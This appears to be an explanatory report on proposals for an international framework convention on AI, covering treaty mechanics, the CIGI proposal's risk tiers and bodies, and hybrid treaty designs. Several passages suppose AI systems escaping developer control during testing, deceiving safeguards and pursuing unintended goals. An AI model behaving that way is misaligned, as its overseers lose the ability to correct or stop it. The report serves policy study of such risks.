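# A Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: The Proposals, the Threats They Address and the Treaty Record

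## What a framework convention is and what rules on AI exist between states

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations General Assembly that states should explore all options for governing artificial intelligence, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI in his own address to the Assembly.

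A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims and general duties, creates standing bodies, and leaves detailed rules to later treaties called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 is the best-known example. Discussion of a framework convention for AI had been limited, and mostly confined to academics and research institutes. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas found many proposals for AI treaties but very few that considered a framework convention.

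### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. This is roughly the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties in general work. Under that definition, a convention, a charter, a pact and a protocol can all have the same legal force, whatever their titles. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and acceptance comes in stages.

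Delegates first negotiate and adopt a text, which governments then sign. A state that signs shows support and must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but for most large treaties it is not yet bound by the duties in the text. It consents to those duties by ratifying, which means sending a formal notice, usually only after its parliament has approved the treaty. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. A state that missed the signing period can often accede instead, with the same effect. The treaty binds the states that consented only once it enters into force, and most treaties set that date by the number of ratifications.

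Years can pass between the stages. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council's list for the following month showed no further ratifications by late November. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, followed by a three-month wait. Since the EU is not a Council member,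 two of the three missing ratifications must come from member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after the wait ends, so even if all three ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would not start until 1 April 2027. Until it takes effect, its duties do not bind even the two parties that have ratified it.

### The two steps of a framework convention

The term "framework convention" describes a two-step method of making treaties. States first agree on a parent treaty that deliberately leaves duties and mechanisms underspecified, and later fill it in through protocols, each with specific commitments on one issue. Villalobos and Maas base their definition on this process. The 1969 Vienna Convention has no category for framework conventions because states began using them only after that year.

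A parent treaty of this type normally contains three kinds of clause:

- **Objectives**, which hold for the convention and for every protocol that may follow.
- **General commitments**, often no more exact than a duty to take "measures" or to develop policies towards the objectives, alone or with other states.
- **Standing bodies**, usually a secretariat for the administration and a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states bound by the convention, which reviews it and negotiates protocols.

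Many ordinary treaties also have clauses like these, but the drafters of a framework convention expect a second round of negotiations and set up the process for it. For example, a hypothetical AI convention might state the aim of keeping people in control of AI systems and oblige each party to take measures to that end. A protocol some years later could then specify the tests a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) must pass before its developer may release it.

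The general commitments in a framework convention are vague, but they are legally binding from the day the convention enters into force. Lawyers call them law-making obligations, meaning that each party must meet them whatever the other parties do. In an exchange of arms cuts, by contrast, one side's duty may depend on the other side's performance. Still, a breach of a duty to "take measures" is hard to prove, because a party can cite almost any measure as compliance. Disputes about compliance become specific only once a protocol has set a number, a deadline or a prohibition.

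The same vagueness makes the parent treaty easier to negotiate and less controversial to join, which is much of its appeal when governments distrust one another. The international lawyer Timothy Meyer, whose work Villalobos and Maas draw on, sees another advantage in setting up a standing forum: states give up some freedom to choose new negotiating partners for each issue, and in return each can count on a seat in later talks. That seat may matter more to a country with no frontier AI company than anything in the first treaty text.

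Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, so a state that wants to join a protocol must also accept the convention's general duties. Some framework agreements, however, have implementing agreements that outsiders may join. A party to the convention does not have to join any protocol, because each is a separate treaty that needs its own ratification. A government can attend the Conference of the Parties for decades and help to shape every protocol without ratifying any of them.

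A framework convention can also include specific duties from the start on issues where states already agree, which makes it a hybrid convention. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, contains precise duties on moving waste across borders, but its negotiators left the harder matter of liability to a protocol.

### Separate treaties, and treaties for a limited group

The main alternative to a framework convention is the piecemeal approach, in which states regulate single issues through separate treaties with no shared parent treaty. One treaty might cover AI in weapons, another the testing of frontier models, and a third the reporting of accidents. Each can be narrow and precise from the start, and a dispute over one need not delay the others. But a piecemeal treaty covers its problem as negotiators understood it at the time and has no built-in way to add further agreements,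 so states have to start again for each new problem, perhaps with a different set of participants. This is a bigger drawback in a field like AI, where systems change from year to year.

A parent treaty does not guarantee that states will agree on later protocols, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. Since 2014 governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention already has protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, and states can add more, but after twelve years they have not adopted one on autonomous weapons. In 2026 the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, spoke of a recent setback to the talks.

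Treaties also differ in who may join. Many framework conventions are multilateral, meaning they are open to all states and intended to reach most of them. Others are plurilateral, with membership limited to a certain group unless the parties agree to admit more. The Council of Europe's AI convention is plurilateral, since a state outside the original group needs the unanimous consent of the parties to join. A smaller group can agree more easily, but states left out of the negotiations may decline to join later. Villalobos and Maas cite the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Brazil did not join until 2022 and India had still not joined when they wrote, in part because neither had taken part in the negotiations. Membership does grow with time, and Kazakhstan acceded to the cybercrime convention in October 2026, 25 years after it opened.

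### The rules that exist in December 2026

Governments have agreed on many texts about AI since the late 2010s, but almost none of them is binding. Hundreds of sets of ethical principles came first, from all kinds of bodies. The two with the most weight were recommendations to governments, one in 2019 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and one in 2021 from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Dwan considers the UNESCO text the most widely supported among states. After generative AI caught the public's attention in 2022, a second wave followed: the G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct for developers, the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and two General Assembly resolutions in 2024. A government that ignores these texts may lose some standing, but it breaks no law. The EU's AI Act is binding, but only as legislation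 within the Union, and it creates no duties between the EU and other countries such as China.

The most recent declaration came five days before Balakrishnan's speech. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the support of 22 leaders. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among them. The leaders want companies to test advanced models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, which is how parties to a treaty check that others are keeping it. As the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the declaration creates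 no agency and sets no technical thresholds.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. The Dialogue is a place for governments to discuss policy and build consensus, according to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN's press summary of that day's meeting.

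The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters that its members were deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That gives the warnings some weight, since 40 scientists from 37 countries had to accept them, but it also means the report will tend to lag behind the newest evidence. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* reported that the panel counted dozens of governance instruments already in use, called them fragmented, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A fuller report should follow in 2027.

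The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva a few days after that report, for two days, with more than 4,000 participants. As its organizers had planned, it produced a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated agreement. The co-chairs said at the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the summary and the panel's report are to inform a second session in New York in 2027, where member states will decide on "common understandings" about AI governance. It is hard to guess how far those understandings will address safety. Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, remembers that some developing countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement that risk needs to be discussed, but describes that agreement as very new.

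The UN already has something like the standing bodies of a framework convention, a regular meeting of states and a source of scientific advice, but no treaty underlies them and no state has taken on a duty through either. Balakrishnan named both as possible foundations for cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. The only binding treaty that states have written specifically for AI across its many uses, the Council of Europe's, is not yet in force. Older law still applies. The treaty that bans biological weapons covers a weapon designed with the help of AI, and under customary law states have a general duty not to let activities on their territory seriously harm others. But these rules predate frontier models and don't cover how to test one or when to stop it.

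### Two threats and four disputed questions

Balakrishnan grouped the dangers of AI into three categories, and the debate over a convention is mainly about two of them, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI, by states or others, to cause severe harm, for example through biological or cyber attacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a similar definition. There is less support for an urgent treaty on his remaining category, which is economic, social and political upheaval.

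The fullest plan for a convention is the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (the CIGI proposal), published in 2024 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It gives priority to the threats of weaponization and loss of control. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid convention because they think a purely general one would probably be as ineffective as many of its predecessors. Others want a treaty that limits or bans the most capable AI, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Still others expect more from technical standards bodies, agreements between two governments or voluntary commitments by companies than from any new global treaty.

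Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether weaponization and loss of control should take priority over harms that people already suffer. The second is whether earlier framework conventions, such as those on the ozone layer and the climate, changed what states did, and did so quickly enough to be a model for AI. The third is whether anyone could check compliance when it would mean inspecting software and the computers that run it. The fourth is whether the leading AI powers would join. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a convention without those two would leave most of that computing power outside its rules.

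## The proposal for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

The CIGI proposal is about two years older than Balakrishnan's speech. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) proposed a parent treaty with nine possible protocols and designed the one on public safety in some detail. Duncan Cass-Beggs, formerly head of strategic foresight at the OECD, runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at CIGI, and Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara were his colleagues there. They called their recommendations preliminary and did not draft treaty articles.

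The design is based on the authors' view that developers could eventually build a superintelligence, and that the last stage of progress might be fast. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one capable AI research assistant can run many copies at once to help build the next model. AI might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than it took to reach human ability. In 2024 the authors saw a small chance that systems posing global risks would arrive within a few years. They wanted institutions in place before then, partly because governments improvising in a crisis may act rashly.

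### Three challenges that cross borders

Governments can handle many AI problems alone, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues identify three that they think no government can address effectively or legitimately by itself: sharing the benefits of advanced AI, reducing its global risks, and deciding how far to develop it.

The paper predicts that markets will fall short in producing AI's benefits and sharing them. Many people lack the means to use AI. The paper cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. Companies and individual governments also have too little reason to pay for goods that help everyone, such as vaccines and green technologies, so the paper suggests that states jointly subsidize the use of AI to produce them. A large share of the new income may also go to the few firms and people who control the most productive systems. One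 remedy it mentions is the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI companies would promise to donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output.

According to the proposal, companies and states are more likely to accept and honour such promises if they make them before the gains arrive. Acceptance seems plausible, since nobody yet knows who would have to pay. It is less certain that they would honour the promises, because whoever receives the windfall will have the strongest reason to back out.

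The proposal plots well over a dozen risks on a chart, including spam, biased algorithms, mass job loss and uncontrolled superintelligence. One axis runs from harm to an individual to harm to the whole world, and the other from harm that people can adapt to up to death or irrecoverable damage. The proposal focuses on weaponization and loss of control as two clear cases of harm that could be both global and extreme, but says that AI could cause other catastrophes too.

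The remaining challenge is who makes decisions about AI. A small group of people in rich countries now chooses which AI systems to build and release, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues think this group has no legitimate authority to impose severe risks on everyone else. Harder choices may follow, such as when to hand oversight of critical systems to AI, whether AI systems could have rights, and whether to build AI far more capable than people. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues found no international process that could make such decisions. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which came later, have not filled that gap.

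### A parent treaty that leaves contested issues for later

The proposal takes the form of a framework convention so that states could act first on urgent issues without losing sight of the rest. Governments could, for instance, conclude a protocol on the most dangerous models while still arguing about how to tax AI profits.

The proposal's breadth may also help to win over developing countries that distrust talk of AI safety. But separate timetables for the protocols are a risk for those countries. Once the states most worried about safety had a safety protocol, they would have less reason to bargain over benefits, and the parent treaty would commit them only in general terms to addressing the whole range of challenges.

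As the treaty's objective, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity, which is wide enough to take in all three challenges. Their principles begin with broad values such as equity and preparedness and then become more specific:

- States recognize that they need to cooperate on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.
- Decision-making is inclusive, so that benefits and risks fall fairly across humanity.
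- The extent of cooperation is in proportion to the scale of the challenge.
- Joint action is strong enough to achieve the objectives in full, but intrudes on state sovereignty as little as possible.
- Parties commit to the full range of challenges and start with the most urgent, such as critical risks to public safety.
- Parties prepare for the worst case and stay ready to adapt to other conditions.

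If someone proposed to inspect a data centre, a government could cite one half of the principle on sovereignty in favour of the inspection and the other half against it. Under the CIGI proposal, states would have that argument while negotiating a protocol, when they would have to say exactly which inspections they accept.

The parent treaty would create only one standing body at first, a Conference of the Parties. The proposal recommends leaving other institutions to the protocols so that governments could agree on the parent treaty sooner. The treaty would still need procedures for reviewing how parties carry it out, promoting compliance and settling disputes.

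### The nine possible protocols

The authors group nine candidate topics under the three challenges and give each a letter.

Sharing benefits:

- **A. Access:** making safe AI tools, and the skills to use them, widely and fairly available.
- **B. Global public goods:** using AI to produce goods that help all of humanity.
- **C. Benefit sharing:** spreading the gains from AI fairly, for example by distributing productivity gains across the world.

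Reducing risks:

- **D. Public safety:** preventing catastrophes such as those from weaponization or loss of control.
- **E. Concentration of power:** preventing a few people or organizations from gaining too much power through control of AI.
- **F. Manipulation:** protecting freedom of thought against extremely persuasive AI.
- **G. Military use:** reducing the global risks of AI in armed forces.

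Making decisions:

- **H. Legitimate and effective decisions:** setting up a way to decide on future AI developments that affect everyone.
- **I. Global reflection:** holding a worldwide discussion about sentient AI and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the list as illustrative. Existing agreements may already cover some of the topics in part, and others may fit better in separate treaties. Several topics also overlap, as when a state's use of AI to design a biological weapon raises questions under both D and G. The overlap between D and H matters more, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues want D early and would give it a council with power over which AI systems anyone may build. If states agreed to that council, they would settle much of H before negotiating it.

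### The protocol on public safety

The proposal works out only protocol D, which it shortens to the Protocol on AI Safety. It gives three reasons for making this protocol an early priority. First, weaponization or loss of control could cause trillions of dollars in damage and millions or even billions of deaths. Second, the danger could arrive within a few years or less. Third, states may find it somewhat easier to agree on safety than on other AI issues, since every society wants to avoid mass death. The proposal adds that governments can negotiate several agreements in parallel, and that other challenges may deserve equally fast progress.

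The argument from shared interest is the least secure of the three. Two governments can both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is or which of them should slow down. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves warn that states will have strong incentives to break joint commitments to gain an advantage.

States that joined the protocol would take on three main obligations. They could not allow anyone in their "sphere of effective control" to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorized it. They would have to follow and enforce common standards, such as rules for developers and computing power suppliers, liability rules, and accreditation of outside safety evaluators. They would also have to cooperate fully with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities.

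These duties are much more exact than the duty to "take measures" in a typical parent treaty. A government that knowingly let a company train a prohibited system would plainly be in breach. The phrase "sphere of effective control" seems to cover more than a state's territory, and would presumably include a data centre on a military base abroad. But the duties bind states, not companies, so each party would first have to pass laws binding its own AI companies.

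The proposal also includes several principles for interpreting these duties. Restrictions should be proportionate to risk, defined as likelihood times severity. They should keep people reliably safe from global catastrophe, with a margin for error, while doing the least possible harm to innovation, prosperity, privacy and liberty. States should accept a global risk only where global benefits justify it, decide on such risks through a representative process, and consider the rights of future generations.

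### Four tiers of risk

How strictly states regulate an AI system would depend on which of four tiers it falls into.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions; each state regulates as it likes |
| Two | Manageable | Everyone involved in development or use needs a licence |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint lab may develop and run the system |
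| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards lower the risk |

Common rules on liability might apply even in tier one. In tier two, national authorities could issue the licences under global standards, which might include third-party safety tests and enough security to stop hackers from stealing the model. Taken literally, the licence requirement would also cover every business that only uses a tier-two system, so the boundary between the first two tiers would greatly affect how many businesses need a licence.

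Tier three is the most unusual part of the scheme because the same system would be legal in the joint lab and illegal in a company's data centre. Cass-Beggs and colleagues justify this on the grounds that companies or countries racing each other may cut corners on safety. A single international lab would have no competitors if the ban outside it held. Tier four amounts to a moratorium, because a prohibited system could move down to another tier once adequate safety and control methods exist.

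The balance between the tiers would depend on how fast AI advances and how well researchers can control it. If AI advances slowly and researchers find good ways to control it, states would need common rules on only a few matters, such as protecting the strongest models from theft and banning the release of dangerous open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Few systems, if any, would belong in the joint lab, and none in tier four. If AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it, many of the most advanced systems would be too dangerous for any company or single government to build, and even the joint lab would refrain from training the most powerful ones. The proposal calls for the same institutions to be ready for either outcome, or for a sudden move from one to the other. A fall in the price of computing power could cause such a move, because many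 more groups could then afford a dangerous system.

The tiers also separate a political question from a technical one. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, perhaps by comparison with aviation, medicines or nuclear power, and scientists estimate how much risk a given system poses. According to Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the methods for estimating that risk are still at an early stage. They include tests for dangerous capabilities and rough indicators such as a model's size and the computing power used to train it.

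### Five bodies to run the protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose five bodies, which states could adapt from existing organizations or create from scratch:

- **A council** makes the political decisions. It sets the risk tiers and the joint lab's priorities, amends the protocol and decides on enforcement, including sanctions. It would also hold deliberative assemblies.
- **A scientific commission** assesses the risk of different types of AI model, updates its assessments as the technology changes, and advises the council and the agency.
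- **An agency** writes the licensing standards, accredits the national bodies that license and audit companies, and checks whether states and firms comply.
- **A laboratory** carries out safety research and is the only facility that may train AI above the limit for licensed developers.
- **An adjudicator** hears disputes between states and recommends remedies or penalties to the council.

If a company wanted to train a model much stronger than any before it, the commission would first estimate the risk of models of that type. The model's tier would depend on how that estimate compared with the council's thresholds. In tier two, a national authority would check whether the company met the agency's standards and could grant it a licence. If the company's home country had no accredited authority, the agency could do the licensing and auditing itself. In tier three, the company could not train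 the model. The joint lab could train it instead, but only if the agency recommended it, the council gave permission, and the likely global benefits justified the risk.

If a government let the company proceed anyway, the agency would recommend a response to the member states and the council could impose sanctions. None of the five bodies would have any force of its own, so enforcement would depend on how far the member states were willing to act against one another.

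The council would hold most of the power, but the proposal does not specify how many seats it would have or how it would vote. Those details could determine whether the United States or China joins. The council could close down a country's leading AI project over that country's objection if it acts by majority, but it might never place a powerful member's system in tier four if every member has a veto.

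### A worked example: the nuclear benchmark and a hypothetical AI system

Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the safety standard for nuclear plants as one point of reference for the political decision. Under that standard, the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core must typically be less than one in 10,000 per year. This limits only likelihood, but they define risk as likelihood times severity, so an AI system can meet a limit on likelihood and still fail a limit on risk, or the reverse.

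The proposal attaches no numbers to its tiers and sets no maximum for likelihood times severity, so the example uses assumed figures. If a nuclear plant is exactly at the limit and severe core damage would kill 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 per year. The example assumes that the council adopts this figure as the maximum for any one AI system.

A hypothetical AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills one million people.

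- **Frequency test:** one in a million is 100 times lower than one in 10,000, so the system passes easily.
- **Likelihood times severity:** 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death per year. That is ten times the maximum, so the system fails.

A system can also fail the frequency test but stay within the maximum expected death toll. For example, an AI system that runs chemical plants might have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 people. That frequency is ten times the limit, but the expected toll is only 0.05 deaths per year. A frequency limit works for reactors because core damage is one well-defined kind of event. AI accidents range from trivial to catastrophic, so a single frequency limit would be too strict for some and far too lax for others.

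Both results depend on the estimate of likelihood. In the earlier example of a system that could kill a million people, a disaster might require four safeguards to fail in the same year, each with a one in 100 chance of failing. A developer who assumes that the safeguards fail independently would multiply the four chances and get one in 100 million. A government evaluator who finds that two of the safeguards rely on the same monitoring software, and would therefore fail together, would multiply only three chances and get one in a million. A university group that argues a model able to deceive one safeguard could deceive them all would put the chance at one in 100.

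| Who estimates | Chance of disaster per year | Frequency test | Expected deaths per year | Likelihood times severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 in 100 million | Pass | 0.01 | Pass |
| Government evaluator | 1 in 1 million | Pass | 1 | Fail |
| University group | 1 in 100 | Fail | 10,000 | Fail |

All three agree on the death toll and on the reliability of each safeguard. They disagree only about whether the safeguards would fail together, and their estimates differ by a factor of a million. Nuclear engineers face the same problem, but they can check their assumptions against decades of operating records. Nobody has such records for a type of AI system that does not exist yet.

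Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a precautionary rule for disputes like this one. Where scientists disagree, regulators should collect a reasonable range of estimates and base their decision on the most conservative. Here the most conservative estimate is the university group's, and the system fails both tests. Cass-Beggs and colleagues like that the rule gives a developer who thinks the figure is too pessimistic a reason to pay for better research on risk. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable, most likely the scientific commission. If the commission rejected the university group's figure, the system would pass the frequency test.

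Actual estimates of the risk from AI also far exceed the nuclear limit. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.35 to 0.74% per year, or 35 to 74 times the limit for a reactor. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade, which is more than 100 times the limit. These are personal judgements about AI as a whole, whereas the nuclear limit applies to one plant, so they do not show that any particular system would fail.

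Even if every AI system meets the same safety standard, the total risk grows with the number of systems. If 100 systems each met the nuclear standard exactly, with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% per year and about 26% over thirty years. A limit for each plant is acceptable in the nuclear industry because the world can recover from a meltdown. If a single AI disaster could kill most of humanity, states would need to limit the total risk from all systems and find a way to divide that limit among countries and companies.

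People who agree on how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is may still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed judged the risk of such a catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. Better science could narrow the range of estimates, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept in pursuing that leadership.

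### Starting with a core group

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want all states to agree quickly on aims and principles in the parent treaty, while a smaller core group adopts the safety protocol. Eventually the protocol would have to apply everywhere, because a single country outside it could build a system that endangers all the others. They urge states to adopt the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible and to improve them over time.

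The proposal names no members for the core group. In its scenario of fast and uncontrolled progress, the group would have to stop its own companies from building dangerous models, and also keep computing power and other inputs from anyone outside the regulated system who might build them. Only states that control the supply of advanced chips and large data centres could do that. Willing countries without such control could set standards for their own companies, but could not enforce tier four on the rest of the world.

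The authors call the necessary cooperation "arguably unprecedented" and cite as obstacles political polarization and tensions between states, which make AI development more secretive and more tolerant of risk. Much of the technology for detecting how others use computing power was not ready when they wrote. They also ask how to persuade states to join bodies that would limit their own investment in AI, and whether anyone can reliably assure the safety of a technology without precedent. If nobody can, tier four would last indefinitely for the strongest systems.

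They weigh this against the size of the stakes, surveys showing that the public is wary of advanced AI, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed. They recommend consulting governments and others on the design, testing it against difficult scenarios, bringing the measures into existing talks such as the AI summits and UN consultations, funding more research, and beginning to draft agreements.

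### Later work by the authors

Clare and Kara soon returned to the question of which AI issues need international rules, in a November 2024 paper with other co-authors. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that cooperation between states is complex and costly. It examines nine policy areas for four conditions that give states a reason to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, the chance for companies to escape strict rules by moving to a laxer country, large differences in governments' ability to regulate, and a need for national systems to work together. A test like this could help to shorten the list of nine protocols, which the CIGI proposal leaves open.

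Clare also continued to work on benefit sharing, with Manning and Dennis. Their paper, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed for AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the profits. They found that researchers had hardly explored why states would share benefits, how they would do it, or whether it was feasible. So protocols A to C are much further from a usable text than the safety protocol is.

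*A Joint International AI Lab* (2025), by Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy, is about the joint lab in tier three. The 2024 paper had justified the lab mainly as a way to avoid a race. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give a further reason in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), a report based on a workshop that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025, with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They fear that a small faction could seize control of a superintelligence and use it to rule permanently, and they doubt that even well-established democracies have strong enough safeguards against this. If rival military powers controlled the lab together, each could threaten to retaliate against any attempt to take it over.

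The 2026 report is also stricter about the most capable AI. Under the 2024 tiers, a system's treatment depends only on its assessed risk. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable. Such systems would therefore start in tier four, and anyone who wants to build them would have to justify moving them out.

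Their sense of urgency has also grown. They now write that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one to two years away, and that even a 5% chance of either within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. Cass-Beggs said at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the world was least prepared for these developments, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

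Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that preventing an uncontrollable superintelligence will probably require a binding agreement that includes at least the leading AI powers. If those powers are unwilling for now, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations of agreements that the AI powers could join later.

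## Designs with binding duties from the start, and proposals for a UN convention

Under the CIGI proposal, states would agree on aims first and take on exact duties later, through protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, both of the Institute for Law & AI, accept that form but worry about the delay, so they favour a hybrid convention with some strong duties from the start. They wrote their chapter in 2024 to complement the CIGI proposal, and Cass-Beggs and Clare commented on it. Villalobos and Maas conclude that a framework convention may be the only tractable route to a global treaty on AI, given rivalry between governments and uncertainty about what it will be able to do.

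In their view the Council of Europe's convention is no substitute for one. Its drafters paid less attention to the risks from the most advanced models and mostly repeated duties that states already had. They also made exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and activities before deployment. The exception for activities before deployment matters a great deal for loss of control, because a frontier model could escape its developer's control during testing.

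### What states would gain and lose

A treaty on many subjects can offer something to every government, but usually only by keeping its duties vague. Such duties set a minimum but no maximum. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, names taxes and price policies as measures that parties may take, and leaves them free to take others. This lets ambitious governments go well past the minimum, but it also lets reluctant ones do as little as the wording allows. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly attributes slow cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to the lack of concrete duties in the climate convention. They question whether it is safe for states to start the same way with AI, which might do harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is more difficult to repair.

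Treaties on a single danger often have stronger means of checking compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, itself obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections. Most framework conventions contain no comparable duty.

Another drawback is slowness. The lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, on whose work Villalobos and Maas rely, argues that states choose a framework convention because they are in a political stalemate, and that they are still in it when they start on the protocols. The climate convention's first protocol, agreed at Kyoto, took effect eleven years after the convention did. But rules written later can also be better. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, before they can foresee its effects, but find it hard to change once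 they know them. States also find multilateral treaties very hard to amend, so a detailed treaty negotiated in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades.

The value of this flexibility depends on what states would learn while they wait. They could learn a lot from several years of minor accidents, but any lesson from an irreversible loss of control would come too late.

A vague treaty is easy to join, which helps participation at first but may hurt it later, because a government can take credit for the parent treaty and refuse every protocol that would burden it. Villalobos and Maas fear that such a convention would give the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. They also suggest that any agreement might be better than none, since the parties could slowly fill the gaps at regular meetings. It is hard to know in advance whether a convention with 190 parties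 and no protocols would keep the subject under discussion or give ministers a reason to stop negotiating.

Villalobos and Maas see the clearest benefit of a shared parent treaty in preventing fragmentation. Without one, they expect two rival agreements. The United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. Countries that felt excluded might then conclude another, perhaps with China's support, on sharing benefits and strictly limiting risks. A framework convention could bring both groups under common but vague duties and leave the details to protocols. Villalobos and Maas cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states agreed in 1980 despite the Cold War, as an earlier treaty that brought rival groups together. The membership could still split if some states ratified only the safety protocol and others only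 the benefits protocol.

A framework convention also commits states to future negotiations with a fixed set of partners. Weaker states would want this because it gives them the guaranteed seat Meyer describes. The same commitment would disadvantage a leading AI power, which could no longer pick the partners most likely to accept its terms on each issue.

### Specific duties in the parent treaty

Villalobos and Maas try to keep the wide scope of a framework convention and fix its weaknesses by putting detailed duties in the parent treaty wherever there is enough political will and technical knowledge.

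Their example of a hybrid, taken from Matz-Lück, is the Basel Convention of 1989. The convention itself, without a further protocol, requires an exporting country to notify the importing country and get its written consent before a shipment of hazardous waste leaves. A protocol on liability for damage caused by such waste followed in 1999, but a quarter of a century later too few states had ratified it to bring it into force. The hybrid form therefore kept the dispute over liability from delaying the rules on shipments, but did little to resolve that dispute.

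Villalobos and Maas propose "red lines" for AI as one of the issues ready for specific duties. States might agree not to develop or deploy highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), or that people could very easily and widely misuse. As evidence of common ground, they cite the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, in which member states called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and what they see as a growing view among governments and experts that some types and uses of AI should be off limits.

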